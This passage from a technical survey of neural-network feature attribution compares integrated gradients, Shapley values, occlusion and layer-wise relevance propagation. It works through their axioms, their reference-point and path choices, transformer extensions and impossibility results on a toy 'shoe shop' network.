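- Sensitivity: if x and r differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradient times input fails this in the saturated example. IG gives zero to features that equal their reference values, so completeness assigns the whole difference to the remaining one.
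- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. IG uses only the function's slopes, which don't depend on how the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP fails this requirement.
- Completeness: the proof above establishes this.
- Dummy: a feature that f never uses must get zero. Its slope is zero everywhere on the line.
- Linearity: this is the same requirement as for Shapley values, but for weighted sums of models. Slopes add in this way, and so do their averages.
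- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes f, and the features have equal values in x and equal values in r, they must get equal scores.

The symmetry axiom doesn't help with the example network. It applies only when x1 = x2, and in that case the line from zero runs along a kink, where the slopes don't exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out the same problem for the function max(x1, x2) at (1, 1).

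Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is unique, in two steps. They first considered path methods, which replace the straight line with some other path γ(t) from r to x:

R_i = ∫ from 0 to 1 of [slope along i at γ(t)] × γ_i′(t) dt

In the shoe shop, putting out all the right shoes and then all the left ones gives (2, 0), and the opposite order gives (0, 2). "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity, citing a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the costs of a project. It also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

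### What the uniqueness claim left out

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demands rise, and it allows only non-negative shares. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must allow negative scores. This also allows attributions along paths that double back, which satisfy all four axioms but can give absurd results.

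In the shoe shop, for example, we could put out the left shoes and then the right, take away the left and then the right, and finally put out the left and then the right again. Taking away the left shoes while the right ones are on the shelf lowers x1's score by 2, and no later step raises it. The resulting scores, (−2, 4), add up to 2, but x1's score is negative even though adding left shoes never reduces the number of pairs.

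Lundstrom and colleagues repair this step with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as any feature moves from its reference value towards its value in x. For models with continuous gradients, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom if and only if it averages path scores over paths on which no feature reverses direction. The result extends to rectifier networks if the paths don't run along kinks.

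The second step also has a gap, because symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in x and in r. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. With suitable units, every feature that differs between r and x runs from 0 to 1, so the path must always have the same shape, and symmetry then makes it straight.

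This still proves only that IG is unique among methods that use a single path. The Shapley value with a fixed reference point averages over all the paths that change one feature at a time, and it satisfies the same axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this alternative but objected that it requires too much computation and uses unnatural inputs that mix parts of x with parts of r. The second objection also applies to IG to some degree, since a photograph at a tenth of its brightness is not a typical training image either.

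Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give sets of axioms that single out IG without assuming a path. One axiom requires that, if f depends only on the sum of its inputs and the reference point is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. This result repairs Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem about proportional shares, whose proof had the same gap as the original claim. The requirement makes sense for investors whose return depends on the total they put in, but it is harder to justify for different kinds of features, such as age and blood pressure.

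Another of their results concerns products of powers, such as f = x1^100 × x2 with x = (2, 2) and a reference point of zero. The Shapley value splits the output equally, because either input at zero makes the output zero. IG divides it in proportion to the powers, so x1 gets 100/101. IG's answer seems better in this case, since a small percentage change in x1 has about a hundred times the effect of the same percentage change in x2. In the shoe shop example, IG's answer seems worse, at least to anyone who thinks left shoes deserve some credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best for all purposes.

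### The choice of reference point

All of these axioms take r as given, and changing r can change the scores completely. In the shoe shop, the starting point could be (0, 1), a single right shoe, instead of (0, 0). Both have zero pairs, so the total to divide is still 2. The line from (0, 1) to (3, 2) starts with fewer left shoes than right and reaches equal numbers at (1.5, 1.5). x1 is credited with 1.5 up to that point, and x2 with 0.5 after it. Adding one shoe to the starting stock therefore changes the scores from (0, 2) to (1.5, 0.5).

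If the reference point is a black image, every black pixel in x has a distance of zero and so gets a score of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem when the picture shows a blackbird. For text, the recommended reference point is a vector of zeros, which isn't a valid input. Sundararajan and colleagues say it works because training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

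*Spectral Integrated Gradients* gives a measure of how much the choice matters in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three reference images on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a faithfulness score for which higher is better:

| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
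| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the reference image from black to blurred nearly doubles IG's score. The paper presents the table as evidence that its own method, Spectral IG, is less sensitive to this choice. But Spectral IG's large lead over IG depends on the black image, since the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.01 with the blurred one.

A common remedy is to average over many reference points. Expected gradients draws them from the training data, so a black pixel gets a score whenever the reference image isn't black there. Lundstrom and colleagues show that adapted versions of the axioms still hold, and that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference points. In the shoe shop, averaging the scores for the reference points (3, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1, 1). But someone still has to choose the distribution of reference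 points. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews this and related remedies, such as weighting the candidates, and describes them as reducing the dependence on the reference point.

Another reply is that the dependence can be useful. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit reference point makes clear which question the explanation answers. A forecaster may well want to know why today's forecast differs from the one for an average day. The same paper warns that an average state may never occur in reality, especially with many variables, and that the model may behave unpredictably there. It also tested IG on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, with the average state as the reference point. All three variables had low scores near the centre of the system's range, partly because IG multiplies the slope by the distance from the reference point, which is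 small for states close to the average.

This reply is convincing when the user has a comparison in mind, but it does not help someone who only wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "boat", because there is no obvious alternative to compare the photograph with.

### Other paths

Even with r fixed, the attributions can depend on the path. In the shoe shop, they are (1, 1) if the path has fewer left shoes than right until there is one of each, and more left shoes than right after that. Switching at other points gives every split between (0, 2) and (2, 0).

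Several methods choose the path to avoid regions where the gradients are noisy or the inputs unnatural. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Guided IG chooses its path step by step to avoid accumulating noise. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* argues that straight lines can cause wrong attributions. Its method uses the model's gradients to define distances between inputs and integrates along geodesics, the shortest paths under that distance. The paper proves that these are the only paths that satisfy a stricter form of completeness, which also rules out cancellation. Exact geodesics are hard to find, so the method approximates them by linking neighbouring data points for small models and by a statistical search for larger ones.

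Methods whose path depends on the model generally lose linearity, one of the axioms used to justify IG. The proof of linearity assumes the same path for every model, but the geodesic for the sum of two models need not be the geodesic for either one. Cleaner heatmaps may be worth this loss, but the case for such a method then depends on its results in tests.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps linearity by taking its paths from a causal graph that the user supplies. It credits a feature for its direct effect on the output and for its effects through other features. The weights on the indirect effects depend only on the graph and on how the features influence one another, not on the model being explained. The paper reports that the method satisfies all but one of the standard axioms, though some hold only under extra conditions on the graph. The exception appears to be the dummy axiom,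 which would fit the method's purpose, since a feature the model doesn't use can still affect the output through one it does.

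## Contribution as a share passed back through the layers

Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients need only a model's outputs or gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also uses the connections between the network's units. It starts from the output score and works back towards the input, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electric current, which splits at every junction of a circuit but keeps the same total.

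### Dividing the score

LRP first runs the network forwards and stores the output of every unit, its activation. It then assigns the whole score to the output unit and moves back one layer at a time. Suppose unit k has the score R_k, and unit j in the layer below feeds it the activation a_j through the weight w_jk. Under the simplest rule, LRP-0, unit j gets a share of R_k in proportion to its term in k's weighted sum. Its own score is the total it receives from all the units it feeds:

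R_j = sum over k of [a_j w_jk / z_k] × R_k

Here z_k is unit k's whole weighted sum. If the units have no biases, the shares at each unit add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the input scores add up to f(x). LRP-0 then satisfies completeness at every layer. A bias takes a share of its own, which never reaches the input.

In the example network at (3, 2), the output unit computes 3 − 1 = 2, so the shares are 3/2 for h1 and −1/2 for h2. Multiplying these by the output score of 2 gives h1 a score of 3 and h2 a score of −1. Since h1 depends only on x1, its full score of 3 goes to x1. The unit h2 computes 3 − 2 = 1, so its shares are 3 for x1 and −2 for x2. Multiplying these by h2's score of −1 gives −3 to x1 and 2 to x2. The totals are 3 − 3 = 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, which match the integrated gradients result of (0, 2).

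LRP-0 becomes erratic when the terms of a sum nearly cancel. A unit that computes 100 − 99 = 1 has shares of 100 and −99, so a small score above it turns into two huge ones below. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number to the denominator:

R_j = sum over k of [a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε)] × R_k

With ε = 1, the shares in this case shrink to 50 and −49.5. They add up to 0.5, so half of the unit's score is lost, while a unit with a sum of 100 loses only about 1%. The rule thus trades some completeness for a weaker influence from units whose inputs mostly cancel.

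Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions:

R_j = sum over k of [a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / (sum over all j of a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk))] × R_k

The term w⁺_jk equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so γ = 1 doubles positive weights. In the example network, the output unit's terms become 6 and −1, which sum to 5. The hidden scores are 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 for h1 and −1/5 × 2 = −0.4 for h2. At h2 the terms are 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so x1 gets 6/4 × (−0.4) = −0.6 and x2 gets −2/4 × (−0.4) = 0.2. x1 also gets 2.4 from h1, for a total of 1.8.

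| γ | Scores of (h1, h2) | Scores of (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) |
| 0.25 | (2.73, −0.73) | (1.17, 0.83) |
| 1 | (2.4, −0.4) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| Very large | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

All four attributions satisfy completeness, but the credit they give x1 ranges from none to all. Setting γ to about 0.19 would give the Shapley values, (1, 1), but the rule provides no basis for choosing that value.

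As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the z⁺ rule, which divides each score among the positive terms only. The αβ rules multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtract the second from the first, with α − β = 1. The z⁺ rule is the case where α = 1 and β = 0.

The first layer of an image network has a rule of its own, because pixels have a fixed range. If pixel i can vary from low_i to high_i, its share at unit k is proportional to

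x_i w_ik − low_i w⁺_ik − high_i w⁻_ik

where w⁻_ik is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. A positive weight multiplies the pixel's distance above its lowest value, and a negative weight multiplies its distance below its highest. Black pixels can therefore receive credit through negative weights, whereas integrated gradients with a black reference image always gives them zero.

### A smoothed chain rule

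The gamma rule is closely related to the gradient. To see how, write each score as the unit's activation times a factor, R_j = a_j c_j. Substituting this into the rule gives

c_j = sum over k of (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) × [a_k / (sum over all j of a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk))] × c_k

With γ = 0 and no biases, the fraction in square brackets is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so the formula becomes the chain rule for slopes in a rectifier network. At the input, c_i is the slope along feature i, so LRP-0 equals gradient times input.

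With a positive γ, the fraction rises gradually from 0 as a unit switches on. For h2 with γ = 1, it is 1/4 at (3, 2) but only about 0.005 at (2.01, 2), where h2 is barely active. Small changes in the input therefore change the scores only slightly. The gamma rule gives (1.995, 0.005) at (2.01, 2) and (2, 0) at (2, 2.01), without the jump that integrated gradients makes between these points. Samek and colleagues compare this smoothing to SmoothGrad, which needs many gradient computations, whereas LRP smooths the slopes in a single backward pass.

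Montavon and colleagues tested the continuity of the z⁺ rule by moving a handwritten digit across an image and tracking the total score in each quarter of the image. The network's output changed little as the digit moved. The scores from sensitivity analysis and from a Taylor expansion of the whole network varied sharply, but those from LRP changed fairly smoothly. Smooth scores aren't always sensible, though. In the shoe shop example, the gamma rule steadily gives most of the credit to the left shoes, even when one of them is spare, because x1 feeds the only unit that raises the output.

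### Why the rule changes with depth

Practitioners usually apply different rules in different parts of a network. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the last layers. LRP-0 follows the gradient closely, so the gradient's noise carries over in deeper stacks. They use the epsilon rule for fully connected layers near the output and for the highest convolutional layers, where it removes weak or contradictory contributions.

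The scores need more smoothing in the lower convolutional layers. After many such layers, it's hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the prediction, so it's more practical to credit a group of pixels that form a feature. The gamma and αβ rules do this by favouring positive contributions. The pixel rule then passes the scores from the first hidden layer back to the image.

These reasons for preferring a rule don't determine a value of γ or the layer at which to switch. Montavon and colleagues suggest using pixel-flipping to choose among rules if the usual ones give unsatisfactory heatmaps. That is reasonable when tuning an explanation for use, but it would give LRP an advantage in a later pixel-flipping comparison with untuned methods. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to choices that papers leave unstated, including modified backward rules, so a reader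 needs to know which rule LRP used at every layer.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), gives the rules a theoretical basis. It makes a separate Taylor expansion at each unit because a whole deep network is too irregular for a single one. A rectifier unit is easier to expand because its function bends only once and the points where its output is zero are easy to find.

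The score R_k depends on the activations below it in a complicated way, through the forward pass and through every division of the score above. DTD replaces this dependence with a simple relevance model:

R_k ≈ c_k × max(0, sum over j of a_j w_jk)

The model treats c_k as a constant. The next step is to choose a reference point r for this unit, a set of activations at which its weighted sum is zero. The unit is linear while it is active, so the first-order Taylor terms account for the whole score, and the share that goes to unit j is

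R_(j←k) = c_k w_jk (a_j − r_j)

Different reference points give different rules. For the gamma rule, start at the actual activations and reduce them all together, those with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast as the others:

r_j = a_j − t a_j (1 + γ) if w_jk is positive, and r_j = a_j − t a_j otherwise

Unit j's share is then t c_k a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk). The shares must add up to R_k, which fixes t and gives exactly the gamma rule.

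The output unit of the example network receives the activations (3, 1). With γ = 1, the reference point has the form (3 − 6t, 1 − t). Its two entries are equal when t = 0.4, which gives (0.6, 0.6). The shares are 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 for h1 and −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4 for h2, as before. For h2, the same procedure gives the reference point (x1, x2) = (1.5, 1.5).

LRP-0 corresponds to a reference point at the origin, far from the actual activations. Samek, Arras and colleagues attribute its noise to this distance. The epsilon rule moves the reference point closer to the activations, although the unit's output at that point is no longer exactly zero. The pixel rule comes from requiring a reference point within the valid pixel range.

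The derivation depends on c_k staying roughly constant between the activations and the reference point. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that it does, because each activation affects c_k only through sums over many units, which dilute its effect. The example network has too few units to dilute the effect much. For h2, c_k is −0.4 at the input (3, 2) and −0.5 at the unit's reference point (1.5, 1.5).

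### Rules that ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that some LRP heatmaps barely depend on which class they are supposed to explain. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

They trace this to the absence of negative shares. Suppose every layer has two units. The first always passes 70% of its score to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes down 40% and 60%. If we compare starting with a score of 1 at one top unit or the other, the resulting scores differ by 0.3 at each unit after one layer, 0.09 after two and about 0.002 after five. Each layer averages the patterns again, until every starting point gives nearly the same one. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative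 entries converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every list of top scores into a multiple of one fixed pattern. Heatmaps usually show only relative scores, so they hide the remaining differences in scale.

Their experiments used 200 ImageNet photographs and two trained networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the scores at an upper layer with two unrelated lists of random numbers and passed both lists down. For most of the modified backward rules, the two results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged too, although it has negative shares. LRP-0 did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative scores influence each other. Tests that randomize the network's weights showed the same split between methods.

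These results count against using the z⁺ rule throughout a network, but not against LRP as a whole. The abstract of *When Explanations Lie* says that every method tested except DeepLIFT ignores later layers. This is too broad, because the paper exempts LRP-0 as a gradient method. The experiments also did not include the gamma rule. The theorem doesn't cover that rule when γ is finite, because some shares are then negative, but the result for α = 2 shows that negative shares alone may not prevent convergence.

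The usual remedy is to use different rules at different depths. Sixt and colleagues tested a version with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, changing the upper layers did change the heatmaps, but mainly by strengthening or weakening whole regions, while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has many convolutional layers after the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, the remedy did not stop the convergence. Such a heatmap may show roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but its fine detail carries little information about that class.

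Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) offered contrary evidence from a test using artificial scenes and questions about them. They found that the z⁺ rule highlighted the objects each question was about, and suggested that convergence might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question changed the heatmap, but asking for an explanation of a wrong answer left it visually the same. Sixt and Landgraf attribute the question's effect to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The question can therefore affect where the heatmap is bright even if the heatmap doesn't reflect how the network chose its answer.

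*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these methods by arguing that their heatmaps represent the input information used in the decision, not a score for each input. This may explain why the heatmaps show recognizable outlines and help find spurious correlations. But accepting this interpretation means giving up the claim that a pixel's value is its share of the prediction, which was the reason for requiring completeness.

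### Does DTD determine the answer?

Sixt and Landgraf's main objection is that DTD itself can justify practically any explanation. The output unit of the example network shows part of the problem. Its weighted sum is zero whenever h1 and h2 are equal, so any point (s, s) can serve as a reference point. The scores for h1 and h2 are then (3 − s, s − 1), which always add up to 2. Setting s to 0 gives LRP-0, setting it to 0.6 gives the gamma rule with γ = 1, and setting it to 1 gives the z⁺ rule. Setting s to 3 gives (0, 2), which assigns all the credit to h2, the unit that lowers the output.

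Choosing the nearest reference point doesn't resolve the problem either. The nearest point to (3, 1) is (2, 2), which gives both hidden units a score of 1. The positive score for h2 makes sense as a comparison with the reference point, where h2 is higher and the output is lower. But LRP-0 gives h2 a negative score, which has a different meaning.

Sixt and Landgraf prove two results about applying Taylor's theorem exactly at every layer. If the reference points stay constant when the activations change slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference point, although DTD was meant to improve on the gradient. If the reference points move with the activations, the scores of the layers below also depend on how fast the points move. The theory barely restricts that rate, so a user can choose it to produce any desired explanation.

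They also show that a reference point must lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the network's slopes must not change between the two. The practical rules don't enforce this. In a small three-layer network with random weights, only 38.7% of the reference points for the gamma rule with γ = 1 met a necessary condition for being in that region. For 13.85% of the points, the output was the same as at the original input, so those points could not explain the output at all.

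The objection succeeds against using DTD as proof that LRP is trustworthy. DTD shows what comparison a rule makes at each unit, but users must choose that comparison, as they choose a value function for Shapley values or a reference point for integrated gradients. Shapley values have a uniqueness theorem once the value function is chosen, and Sixt and Landgraf point out that DTD has no equivalent theorem. Defenders of DTD can still answer that its rules were never presented as exact, and that requiring valid activations or pixel values rules out some reference points. The experiment also used an untrained network, so it disproves a general guarantee but doesn't measure how misleading the scores are in practice.

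### Equal functions, different explanations

The example network returns the smaller of its inputs by starting with x1 and subtracting any excess over x2. Another network can start with x2 instead:

f = max(0, max(0, x2) − max(0, x2 − x1))

The two networks have the same output for every input. At (3, 2), the new hidden units have activations 2 and 0, so the first one gets the whole score and passes it to x2. The gamma rule gives (0, 2) for this network for any γ, compared with (1.8, 0.2) for the original network with γ = 1. The z⁺ rule gives (2, 0) for the original network and (0, 2) for the new one.

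This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that equal functions get equal explanations. LRP-0 meets the requirement for rectifier networks because it equals gradient times input. The z⁺ rule provides another violation with the function that returns the larger of two inputs. For the input (1, 2), Montavon and colleagues' network for this function gets scores of (0.5, 1.5), which are also the Shapley values, while the equivalent network max(0, max(0, x1) + max(0, x2 − x1)) gets (1, 1).

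Samek, Arras and colleagues accept LRP's dependence on the network's structure in return for its advantages. Dividing the problem into layers makes suitable reference points easy to find and the scores less noisy, and a method that uses only the overall function cannot do this. One can also argue that the difference in explanations is informative. In the shoe shop, one clerk might count the left shoes and subtract those without a partner, while another does the same with the right shoes. Both would report two pairs, but the explanations of how they reached that number should differ.

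However, a user who asks which features a prediction depends on usually doesn't care how the network's calculations are arranged. Training may produce one arrangement or another for reasons unrelated to the task. LRP users normally merge batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations, into neighbouring layers before computing scores. This can change the attribution even though the network still computes the same function.

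The violation is therefore a defect if the explanation is meant to provide the functional understanding that Montavon and colleagues aim for. It need not be a defect in a study of the network's internal computation, but the scores should then describe that computation correctly, which is hard to establish because γ can be chosen freely.

### Attention layers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, include steps that the basic LRP rules don't cover. An attention layer computes weights for how much each word should draw from every other word, then multiplies them by values also computed from the words. Both factors depend on the input, as in an LSTM's gates. Gradient times input counts such a product twice, as it did for x1 × x2.

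Early work avoided part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, but did not carry it back to the input words. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, as the main reasons for unreliable gradient explanations. To fix this, it treats the attention weights and the scale of the normalization as constants in the backward pass. All the credit then goes to the values rather than to the computation of the attention weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the fully connected blocks between attention layers.

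*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to the attention weights. When the network multiplies two computed quantities, the rule gives half of the score to each. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, and each factor gets 1. A Taylor expansion is then used to pass the attention weight's share back through the softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1. The computation takes about as much compute as one backward pass and also scores the network's internal units. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful attributions than competing methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and on vision transformers. Two of LRP's inventors, Lapuschkin and Samek, co-wrote the paper, so independent tests matter here too.

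*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports a less favourable result from one such test, which compares LRP with leave-one-out, or occlusion applied to one word at a time. It shows that the equal split violates implementation invariance. For a product of three factors, computing (a × b) × c gives half of the score to c and a quarter each to a and b, while computing a × (b × c) gives half to a. Simplified attention layers allow this kind of regrouping. The paper also finds that treating the attention weights as constants, as the 2022 method did, brings the scores closer to leave-one-out. Passing credit through more of the network can thus make the scores agree less with the effect of removing a word. Leave-one-out also has faults, such as double counting, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which score is wrong.

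*Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies a different omission, the credit due to word positions. A transformer receives both the identity and order of words, so an attribution that covers only identity can miss part of what the prediction depends on.

Other recent work makes LRP easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs it on the graph of elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients, so users don't have to write a new backward pass for each architecture. The scores can still depend on how the programmer arranged those operations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements attention LRP as the input times a modified gradient and applies it to transformers that forecast time series. It averages the absolute scores over many inputs as a substitute for the average squared slope, so it uses LRP to measure a whole model's sensitivity rather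 than to divide up a single prediction.

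## When the methods agree, and what none of them can guarantee

Occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients (IG) and LRP give different scores for the example network, but on some models they give exactly the same ones. Samek and colleagues state four equivalences as propositions, and the proofs show which model properties the agreement depends on.

### Where the methods coincide

The methods agree most widely on a linear model without a constant term, f = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d, with zero as the reference point. Setting x_i to zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, which is its occlusion score. The drop is the same whichever other features are present, so averaging over all orders of adding features gives a Shapley value of w_i x_i too. The slope along feature i is w_i everywhere, so gradient times input, a Taylor expansion at zero and IG also give w_i x_i. LRP-0 passes through only one unit,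 where it assigns feature i the fraction w_i x_i / f(x) of the score f(x), which is again w_i x_i. Adding a constant b to the model changes none of these scores, which then add up to f(x) − b.

Samek and colleagues conclude that all explanation methods behave consistently on such a model. Their proof supports this for the methods and settings it covers, but some other methods give different results. For f = x1 − x2 at (6, 2), the methods in the proof give (6, −2), whereas the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives (4.8, −0.8), because it doubles the positive term before dividing the score between the inputs. Conditional Shapley values can also differ. For the linear model f = x1 with a second input that copies the first, they give half of the credit to the copy, even though its weight is zero.

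Occlusion and Shapley values with zero replacement also agree on additive models, f = f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d), even when the parts are nonlinear. Both give feature i the change in its own part, f_i(x_i) − f_i(0), since no other feature affects that part. IG from zero gives the same score, because integrating a part's slope from 0 to x_i gives its total change. These three methods can therefore disagree only if features interact. Gradient times input can differ from them even without interactions if a part is nonlinear, because the slope at x_i may differ from the average slope between 0 and x_i.

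Two of the propositions concern rectifier networks without biases, where IG from zero and LRP-0 both equal gradient times input. The slopes are constant between zero and x, so IG's average is just the gradient at x, and LRP-0 follows the ordinary chain rule. Samek and colleagues describe this shared result as a Taylor expansion at εx, a point very close to zero, because at zero every unit is at its bend, where the slope is undefined.

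This agreement is not independent confirmation that the scores are right. The methods match because they all read the same gradient, including its noise.

When biases make the output saturate, IG no longer agrees with gradient times input and LRP-0. For example, f = 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) rises to 2 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, IG gives x the full score of 2, but gradient times input gives it 0. LRP-0 also gives x a total of 0, because it sends 4 through one hidden unit and −4 through the other, and it assigns the remaining 2 to the bias. Most trained networks have biases, so the equivalence between IG and gradient times input is mainly useful for understanding the methods.

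The last proposition shows that the gamma rule is equivalent to one step of deep Taylor decomposition (DTD). This step finds each unit's reference point by shrinking its input activations, with those that have positive weights shrinking 1 + γ times as fast as the rest. The proof works unit by unit, so it does not provide a single reference input for the whole network. Occlusion has a weaker theoretical basis on deep rectifier networks, where Samek and colleagues do not connect it to any of their three frameworks (Shapley values, Taylor expansions and DTD).

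### One network, four answers

The example network is a rectifier network without biases, so IG and LRP-0 agree on it. Its output at (3, 2) comes entirely from the interaction of the two inputs, which leaves the other methods free to differ:

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 4 | Fall in output when the feature goes to zero |
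| Shapley values with zero replacement | 1 | 1 | 2 | Average effect over both orders of arrival |
| IG from zero, LRP-0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Slope times distance |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | Share of each unit's score, favouring positive terms |

Occlusion and Shapley values use the same replacement for missing features, but occlusion measures each feature's effect as if it were added last, while Shapley values average the feature's effect over both orders.

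Shapley values and IG both satisfy completeness and start from (0, 0), but their paths differ because Shapley values change one feature at a time and IG changes both features together. Occlusion removes a whole feature at once, whereas IG adds up the effects of small changes.

On this network, IG gives the same result as the gamma rule with γ set to 0, which is LRP-0. The gamma rule differs more fundamentally from occlusion and Shapley values because it depends on how the network is wired, while they need only the network's outputs.

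Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: the value function, the reference point, the path, the distribution of the perturbed inputs (for methods like LIME) and the rule for passing scores back. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a heatmap is meaningful only together with the choices behind it. The disagreement extends beyond tiny networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

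Users can work out what each score measures from the method's assumptions, but not which score to trust. Axioms can't settle this either, since Shapley values with a fixed reference point and IG both satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. Users could instead choose a method by whether they can reliably answer their questions with its scores.

### Questions that complete scores cannot answer

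Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some natural questions about a model's behaviour. For example, a user may try to infer from the scores for one prediction whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

Any rule for drawing this inference has a sensitivity, the probability of detecting the behaviour in the least favourable model that has it, and a specificity, the probability of ruling it out in the least favourable model that lacks it. A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1/2, while always answering "yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The sum is 1 in both cases, and the theorem shows that no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher sum if the class of possible models is rich enough.

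Completeness has its usual meaning here, except that the output may also be compared with the average output over a distribution of reference points. The argument needs linearity only for additive models, where each feature's score must be the one it would get if its own part were the whole model. Together, the two properties fully determine the scores on additive models. With a single reference point r, feature i must receive f_i(x_i) − f_i(r_i).

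This formula contains the values of f_i at only two points, so the scores carry no information about its shape near x_i. Suppose that a lender scores applicants by how many credit cards they have, and that the lender's model is one of these three:

| Model | 0 cards | 1 card | 2 cards | 3 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: max(0, x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat: 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
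| Falling: 3 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An applicant with two cards wants to know whether a third would help. With zero cards as the reference point, every complete method gives the feature a score of 2 in all three models, because the output is 2 and there is no other feature to credit. Suppose the applicant uses a rule that, given this score, answers "yes" with probability p. The rule is right with probability p if the model is rising and 1 − p if it is falling. These probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can beat chance on both. Adding more features to an additive model doesn't change this, because it leaves this feature's contribution the same.

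The proof also requires the model class to contain models that behave differently near x but have the same scores. This means the class must be flexible enough to bend the function in one place without changing it elsewhere. If the comparison is with an average over many reference points, changing the function near x can shift that average. The function must then also be able to change away from x to compensate, and some of the reference points must lie there. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but rectifier networks without biases are not. With one input, such a network is a straight line on each side of zero, so an output of 2 at x = 2 forces a slope of 1. More generally, on these networks, dividing a feature's IG score, computed from a zero baseline, by the feature's value gives the exact slope.

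Other researchers have described Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem too broadly. It concerns what a user can infer from scores that already meet requirements such as completeness and linearity. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads summarize it as a proof that these two properties cannot coexist, but IG has both. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

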